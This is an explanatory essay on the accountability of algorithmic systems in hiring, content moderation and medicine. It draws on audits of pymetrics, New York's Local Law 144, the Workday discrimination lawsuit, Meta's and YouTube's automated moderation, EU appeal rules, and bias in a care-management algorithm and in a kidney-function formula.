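Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics' models had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, an impact ratio of 0.90. When positions were examined separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. If the models had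 recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended.

pymetrics said it tested every model before use, so why did so many fail with real applicants? The test group may have differed from the people who applied, as Wilson and colleagues had warned, but neither study establishes the cause. pymetrics told the auditors that it re-tested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, which would help only later applicants.

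Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the figures prove. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Legally, a low ratio is only a first step, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position, which New York's guidance does not require.

pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them whenever she applied for another job through its platform. Of the people in the data who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

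The researchers had no measure of ability, so some of these people may not have been good candidates. But even the least successful of the 939 applicants in the simulation passed 52 of the 495 models. Some people whom the software kept rejecting might have succeeded elsewhere, and they could not have learned this from a yearly table of impact ratios.

### Why so few employers published audits

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the documents that Local Law 144 requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

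Nobody outside the companies can know whether the other 253 were breaking the law. An employer might not use a screening tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer posts nothing and could either have broken the law or have nothing to report. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for lower-paid work. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

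In the audits they found, only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate that rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The published ratios therefore probably come from a favourable selection of tools, although the study cannot prove this.

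The law's drafters hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools, but it also gives employers a reason to hide a bad result. The penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.60 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York.

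### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that the city's department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. A company can have more than one problem, so these figures don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

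The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. It also depended on complaints, and the auditors found that 75% of the test calls they made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. None of the department's promises would require a tool to pass its audit. Demonstrations could help most, because they would let officials check an employer's claim that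 its tool is outside the law. Better complaint handling will help less, since applicants can seldom tell whether a covered tool has scored them.

### The lawsuit against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The employers made the final decisions, and Workday still describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue.

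The first dispute was therefore whether discrimination law applied to such a company. Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

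In July 2024 the court let part of the amended case proceed. It rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates. But it found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which could make Workday their agent, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but kept the disparate impact claim.

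The agency theory matters because an employer may not understand the software it has bought, while the vendor can answer that it never rejected anyone. New York's law does not solve this problem, because it makes employers, and explicitly not vendors, responsible for the audit. Workday can alter its model, which most employers cannot do. By its own count, more than 11,500 organisations use its software, though not all of them use the disputed features.

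In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, allowing other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Workday objected that its tools' effects on applicants varied by employer. Lin replied that the alleged injury was the same for everyone, the loss of "the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

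Workday then argued that the disparate-impact rule in the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants. Two federal appeals courts had read the law that way in other cases. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, but she dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint did not explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities (HR Dive, 2026). Applicants can hardly know how it does so before they see how the software works. Three weeks later, the plaintiffs amended the claim to allege that the tools used information such as medical leave and employment gaps, which often accompany illness. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June Lin also allowed applicants across the country to bring claims under California's employment law because Workday has its headquarters there.

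By the autumn more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the existing collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused any rejections, and that the expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over contain no ages.

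Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long string of rejections weaker evidence of a biased tool. The feature could still have an effect that these accounts don't reveal, because most applications fail anyway. If software cut older applicants' chances of success from 5% to 3%, nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence, but two-fifths of those who would otherwise have succeeded would fail. Detecting that would take records of scores, ages and outcomes.

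Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the people who joined will have to sue individually, and few are likely to over jobs they might not have got anyway. So far the case has established that a vendor may be legally responsible for its software, but it has not produced compensation or a finding of discrimination.

### Whether an audit can stand in for accountability

Vendors argue that software is easier to correct than people. pymetrics (2023) compared an audit to the safety tests a new car undergoes before anyone drives it, and said that developers must remove any bias they find. This is a good argument for testing, because a recruiter's prejudice is hard to measure and slow to correct, while pymetrics could compare thousands of pass rates before anyone applied. Employers can also fairly say that an audit may prevent a harm that a court would take years to examine.

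New York's law is weaker than car safety rules. A car that fails a safety test does not go on sale, but an employer in New York can keep using a hiring tool with a very poor impact ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a company's work on software to help employers comply with the law, and reports problems with the law's metrics, the data it relies on and the demographic groups it includes. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring tools and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own". It called for specific standards and a regulator to enforce them.

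Local Law 144 does not formally replace liability, since it preserves every applicant's right to sue, though an applicant who wants to challenge her own rejection still has to find a lawyer. The risk is that the law narrows the question of whether hiring is fair to what the audit measures. An employer can cite a ratio of 0.92 as evidence that its hiring is fair, even though the ratio may combine many different jobs, omits age and disability, and does not show whether the tool can identify good workers.

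Audits and lawsuits could support each other. A well-designed audit would have collected the data on age that the Workday plaintiffs lack, and a vendor that expects lawsuits has more reason to fix a bad ratio. But the expectation of lawsuits also leads employers to withhold audits. A legislature could bar the use of published audits against the companies that publish them, which would make more results public but deprive plaintiffs of evidence. Requiring every employer that uses such a tool to file its audit with the city, with separate figures for each job, would avoid that tradeoff because employers could no longer withhold their results.

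Connecticut has instead strengthened liability. Since 1 October 2026, employers there can no longer use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

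## Social media: classifiers in place of human reviewers

In March 2020 the pandemic led YouTube and Facebook to send many of their content reviewers home and let classifiers make more decisions. In the next quarter YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos, and the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Facebook caught less self-harm content and offered almost no appeals. Both companies brought reviewers back later that year. Meta, Facebook's owner, is now replacing reviewers again, this time by choice and with better software.

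People whose posts are removed usually get a notice and a chance to appeal, whereas job applicants seldom learn that software rejected them. Platforms can therefore count how often they reverse a removal, which gives some idea of how often they were wrong.

### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a post, classifiers estimate how likely it is to break the platform's rules. Platforms commonly have software remove the post immediately if its score is above a high threshold, and send it to a human reviewer if its score is above a lower one. Other posts stay up unless a user reports them.

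Users can appeal a removal. On Facebook and Instagram, a person would then normally look at the post again, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Repeated removals can also lead to larger penalties. On YouTube, a second "strike" for a violation bars the creator from posting for two weeks, and three strikes within 90 days end the channel.

Reviewers also keep the classifiers working. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers' decisions train the company's software, and that reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software every quarter.

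### What happens when the reviewers leave

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, and 7,000 of them break its rules. The classifier is almost certain that 2,000 posts are violations, and 1,900 of them are. It is unsure about another 10,000, of which 4,000 are violations. The remaining 1,100 violations get low scores and nobody notices them. For simplicity, suppose reviewers never make mistakes.

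| What happens to the 10,000 uncertain posts | Wrong removals | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check them | 100 | 1,100 |
| Software removes them all | 6,100 | 1,100 |
| Software leaves them all up | 100 | 5,100 |

Without reviewers, the platform wrongly removes thousands more posts or misses thousands more violations. An intermediate threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better classifier helps by leaving fewer posts in the uncertain group. Real reviewers also make mistakes, so the first row overstates their accuracy.

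### YouTube removes more

YouTube said that in 2020 it could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. It decided to "cast a wider net" instead, knowing that its software would remove some videos that broke no rule.

The table combines removal totals from Tubefilter (2020) with appeal and reinstatement figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

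| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals rose by 87% on these totals, although YouTube wrote that they had "more than" doubled. Creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often.

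YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy in the areas it considered most dangerous. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. In child safety, the software took down dares and challenges that were posted innocently but might have endangered minors.

These figures don't show how many of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. The 1.4% that were reinstated is a reasonable minimum, since many people never appeal and their wrongly removed videos stayed down. The true share was probably well below 50%, because creators who think they followed the rules are more likely to appeal than spammers are.

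YouTube limited the harm of mistaken removals. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube gave no strike unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned extra resources to appeals. A creator might therefore lose a video to the software but was less likely to lose her channel. YouTube removed roughly 2 million channels in each of the two quarters.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's report, which called the machines "overzealous censors".

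### Facebook suspends appeals

Facebook missed more harmful content in some categories because it had fewer reviewers. Guy Rosen (2020), then the company's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that with fewer reviewers the company had acted on less suicide and self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. He explained that Facebook relied heavily on people to review this material and to improve the software that finds copies of it.

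Instagram's removals for child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about a million in the first quarter of 2020 to 481,000 in the second. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that they returned to a million in the third quarter, and that removals for suicide and self-injury rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million. Facebook was still short of reviewers but was giving them the most sensitive material first, including both of these categories. The recovery therefore fits Rosen's explanation, although the company had also improved its detection software.

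The figures for self-harm on Facebook itself are weaker evidence. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) gives 5 million removals in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of the fall came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, so something other than their absence must explain much of it.

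By contrast, the amount of hate speech Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million pieces in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, which Rosen credited to better detection in English, Spanish and Burmese. He also reported that the "proactive detection rate", the share of this content that Facebook found before any user reported it, had risen from 89% to 95%. This rate is a poor compliance metric because wrong removals count towards it as much as right ones. A classifier that took down thousands of harmless posts nobody had complained about would raise it.

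The usual check on such mistakes was mostly missing. Facebook could not always offer appeals in the second quarter. It let people register their disagreement, then reviewed many of these cases and restored some posts. On Instagram the number of appeals fell to zero. EFF compared the results for posts that Instagram had removed as terrorist content:

| Instagram, terrorist content | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
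|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 440,000 | 380,000 |
| Appeals | 8,100 | 0 |
| Restored after an appeal | 500 | 0 |
| Restored without an appeal | 190 | 70 |

The contrast was sharper for child nudity and sexual exploitation. Instagram restored 16,200 posts in that category after appeals in the first quarter, but only 10 in the second, when users could not appeal. Instagram's software was probably still making mistakes. EFF warned that posts removed as terrorism often include records of war crimes and other abuses, and that Muslim and Arab communities suffer most of the harm.

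Facebook reported that in the second quarter it restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, without any appeals from users. This complicates EFF's argument that posts get restored because of appeals. Perhaps Facebook found a fault that had affected many posts and restored them together. A company is much less likely to notice a single misjudged post unless the person who wrote it can complain.

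### What the 2020 figures cannot show

The pandemic came close to being a natural experiment, because YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home in response to the virus, not because their classifiers were ready. But people also spent more time online that spring and posted about different things, including a new disease, so there may have been more harmful material to remove. Facebook was also extending its software to more languages. Removal counts alone therefore can't show the effect of replacing reviewers with classifiers.

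Facebook normally used prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content, to judge whether users were seeing more harm. For the second quarter, it could not calculate prevalence for violent content or adult nudity. According to a note in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), the shortage of reviewers affected its ability to measure prevalence and to offer appeals. The shortage therefore also made it harder for Facebook to tell how having fewer reviewers affected users.

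The success rate of appeals to YouTube is better evidence, because it doesn't depend directly on how many videos people uploaded. But it reflects YouTube's decision to remove more videos as well as the quality of its classifiers. If YouTube had kept its thresholds for removal high, fewer appeals might have succeeded, but more harmful videos would have stayed up. The classifiers of 2020 were also far weaker than the language models that platforms use today, so the episode can't be used to predict how often those models will be wrong.

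### Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and would rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its reviewers. These vendors include Accenture (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Meta promised to switch only after the new systems had consistently outperformed its current methods.

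Meta had reasons other than speed. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They could also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. For someone who posts in a language that no reviewer reads, a model that understands the language could be a real improvement.

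The *Financial Times* reported that by June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta. The company aimed to reach 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that insiders thought Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this, as well as some employees' claims that it was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance.

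TikTok has also shifted more of its moderation work to AI, putting hundreds of those jobs in Britain at risk in August 2025.

A serious argument for replacing human reviewers is that the work harms them. They spend their days looking at violence and abuse, and EFF notes that most of them work in poorer countries, usually in precarious jobs and without adequate protection from trauma. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Meta wants AI to take over "repetitive reviews of graphic content", which is hard to object to. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who complains that critics disapprove both when moderators suffer and when software replaces them. Heer agrees that Meta will be criticized either way, but replies that it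 chose to build platforms too large to manage well.

The dilemma is less severe for appeals. Platforms can let software make most first decisions, sparing reviewers most of the worst material, and still have a person hear the much smaller number of appeals. Meta made a limited promise of this kind in March, when it wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. It didn't promise that a person would decide each of those appeals, and it made no similar promise about ordinary posts.

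### What Meta's error figures measure

Meta's main evidence is that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If that is right, the new systems wrongly remove fewer posts and miss fewer violations than reviewers do at the first decision, unlike the classifiers of 2020. That would ease the trade-off between these two errors that YouTube faced when its reviewers left.

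An average can hide large differences between kinds of content. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that affected users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. The accounts are anonymous, come from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and include no error rate. They are compatible with Meta's figure, since a system could do much better on scams in English and worse on satire in Swahili.

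The figure also covers only single decisions, while users depend on the first decision and the appeal together. An appeal is most useful when whoever decides it is likely to make different mistakes from the first reviewer. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 of 1,000 harmless posts, and everyone affected appeals. If a second reviewer is also wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first, 10 posts stay down. A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes wrongly removes 87, but if a similar model decides the appeals and repeats half of those mistakes, about 44 posts stay down. Human reviewers also make some of the same mistakes as each other, so the real difference may be smaller.

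heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on the decisions human reviewers had made in appeals. If people hear fewer appeals, Meta will have less new material of this kind for training and testing as slang and politics change.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. This percentage doesn't measure what share of removals were mistakes, because the denominator is everything people posted, "hundreds of billions" of items, nearly all of which broke no rule. If the total was 200 billion, the claim would be true even with 199 million wrong removals, though the actual number may be far lower. Meta also disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives late that year. Both figures predate the change it announced in March.

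### Disabled accounts and two elections

Losing an account does more damage than losing a post, particularly to someone who earns a living from the account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several cases that the *New York Times* had investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March Meta accused her of fraud and deception and flagged her accounts for deletion. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

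After hackers took over her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. These cases suggest that Meta's appeals were failing before the new models took over more of the work, but they are not evidence against the new models. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta has been moving account support to an AI assistant, and in May hackers used its customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

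The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions, took its first case about disabled accounts this year. It received more than 750 public comments, and many users told it that no person had overseen their appeals (Bell, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, 2026). In June, the board agreed that Meta was right to ban a user who had threatened a journalist, but raised "due process concerns" about how the company disables accounts (Oversight Board, *Multiple Case Decision*, 2026).

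Two mistakes in October affected people with far more influence than the Hansons. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that security software had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts at high speed. Because the fault was in security software, the suspension is little evidence of how well language models judge posts.

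In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting its reach. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. It gave the court a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever software restricted a presidential campaign's ad account. The 60,000 petitioners had also asked for human review, but the court order got the two candidates a faster version. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not fully complied, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine it.

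The Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised both failures in a statement on 20 October (Oversight Board, 2026). They asked why No Kings was not in Meta's cross-check programme, which guarantees human review before the company acts against important civic groups, and said that expert reviewers should have handled the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts. They also complained that Meta publishes counts of its activity, such as account removals, but not measures of how well its enforcement works during elections. Programmes like cross-check make sense when reviewers are scarce, but everyone outside them has to rely on ordinary appeals.

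### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to let users appeal moderation decisions free of charge. Platforms must decide these appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", so a model may help with a decision but cannot make it alone. The Act doesn't specify how closely a person must review each case, and a reviewer who approved a model's recommendations every few seconds would add very little.

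According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. Most of these roughly 50 million corrections probably would not have happened without a way to complain. The 30% figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to contest.

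Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Their rulings do not bind the platforms, although the Act requires platforms to engage with the bodies in good faith.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The number has risen sharply but is still tiny compared with the tens of millions of complaints that platforms handle themselves. Totals for different bodies are hard to add up or compare because the bodies started at different times and report on different periods, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of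 DSA Dispute Settlement*.

The centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first 1,500 rulings. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that not all of these reversals meant the platform had misjudged the content. It also notes that the centre started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. This funding might raise doubts about the centre's independence, though a body that favoured platforms would be unlikely to overturn so many of their decisions.

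Getting platforms to cooperate has been a bigger problem. The centre complained that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were often slow to cooperate and that YouTube was particularly uncooperative, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. An outside body can't easily judge a post that the platform won't show it.

People who have lost a whole account are worst off. The centre asks the platform for the last item it moderated from the account, but Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply it in the vast majority of cases. They had provided material in fewer than 150 disputes over suspended accounts. The Hansons live in the EU and could in principle have gone to such a body after Meta refused them another review, but the body would have needed Meta's help to decide whether the ban was fair. Platforms, regulators, dispute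 bodies and the Commission are now discussing common standards for sharing this material.

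## Two medical formulas: one corrected, one corrected with redress

In 2019 researchers showed that an algorithm American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care selected too few Black patients, because it predicted medical costs instead of illness. In a test, predicting a mixture of health and cost removed 84% of the bias, but the researchers described no step to help patients the algorithm had already passed over. A different formula overstated Black patients' kidney function, which set them back in the queue for a transplant. The US transplant network banned the formula in 2022, and from January 2023 it also required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. By mid-2025 more than 21,000 people had been credited with waiting time.

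Unlike most people whose posts Meta removes, the patients in these two cases generally could not have known that a formula had put them at a disadvantage, so any redress depended on someone else looking for them.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Care-management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. Each year the algorithm scored every patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider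 enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty that makes it harder to reach a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

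The kind of audit New York requires for hiring tools would have missed this. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than it selected white patients. The shortfall appears only when one compares the scores with how ill the patients were.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated a list with no racial gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

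That simulation used information about patients' actual illnesses, which no model has in advance. The researchers also trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table shows the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
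|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share but found fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Predicting cost was therefore defensible, though the researchers point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and do not reduce costs overall.

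Doctors could have corrected the list but barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the model's label to an index combining health and cost, keeping its inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

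The repair was simple and effective because the fault lay in what the developers had trained the model to predict. But the 84% comes from a test on stored data. The researchers said they were working with the company, unpaid, on a better version for a future release, so their paper cannot show how many patients the repair reached.

The paper also doesn't mention any attempt to find the patients who had missed out. A corrected model would have helped some of them anyway, because the hospital scored everyone again each year. A woman whom the old model left out in 2014 could have qualified under the new one if she was still ill. But she would not have got back the year of care, or been compensated for any harm that uncontrolled diabetes or high blood pressure had meanwhile caused.

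### How the kidney formula delayed a transplant

Doctors judge kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter blood. This rate is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 1999 the standard equations raised the estimate for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at 21% in the first equation and 16% in a later one.

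The estimate (eGFR) affects when a patient joins the queue for a kidney. An adult on the transplant list starts building up waiting time when her eGFR is 20 millilitres per minute or less, or when she starts regular dialysis, whichever comes first. Candidates who have waited longer generally get a kidney sooner.

For a man whose creatinine level *c* is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation published in 2009 is

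eGFR = 141 × (*c* / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black.

Suppose a white man and a Black man on the list are both 50 years old and have a creatinine level of 3.5. The white man's eGFR is 19.2, so his waiting time begins. The Black man's is 19.2 × 1.159, or 22.3, so his does not. He would not qualify until his eGFR without the multiplier fell to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3.

The delay depends on how quickly his kidneys fail. A fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months at 2 points a year, but less than seven months at 5. Published estimates of the typical delay also vary. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports a median of half a year, while Obayemi and colleagues cite a model that put it at 1.9 years.

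### The dispute over the 2021 formula

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation that omits race. Obayemi and colleagues report that some experts considered this an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Others replied that it was unscientific to sort patients into two races while ignoring their ancestry and social circumstances.

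The new equation drops the multiplier and uses refitted values for the other numbers. For the same man, it is 142 × (*c* / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ. The refitting changes the result for both men in the example.

| eGFR at age 50 with a creatinine level of 3.5 | Black man | White man |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 22.3 | 19.2 |
| 2021 equation | 20.4 | 20.4 |

The two men now get the same answer, but the white man, who qualified before, now has to wait slightly longer. The objection about accuracy arises because one equation has to fit everybody. If Black people in the underlying studies had more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, for whatever reason, a shared equation will tend to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others.

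Laboratories could reduce this problem by also testing for cystatin C, another substance in the blood. When researchers combined it with creatinine in a 2012 equation, the multiplier for Black patients shrank to 8%, which suggests that the gap depended partly on which substance they measured.

### What the new formula left undone

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not cover Black people already on the transplant waiting list.

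If the white man in the example had started waiting in December 2020 and the Black man in August 2022, correcting the formula would leave the Black man 20 months behind until one of them got a kidney. In the care-management programme, a new score replaced the old one each year, but a transplant queue preserves past errors because it ranks people partly by when they started waiting.

The network's figures show only small changes in the first year after the ban. *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) found that the share of kidney transplants going to Black patients rose from 28.5% to 29.5%. Among Black patients joining the list, the share not yet on dialysis rose from 26.3% to 28.4%. Some of these gains may not be due to the new formula, because hospitals began restoring lost waiting time halfway through that year.

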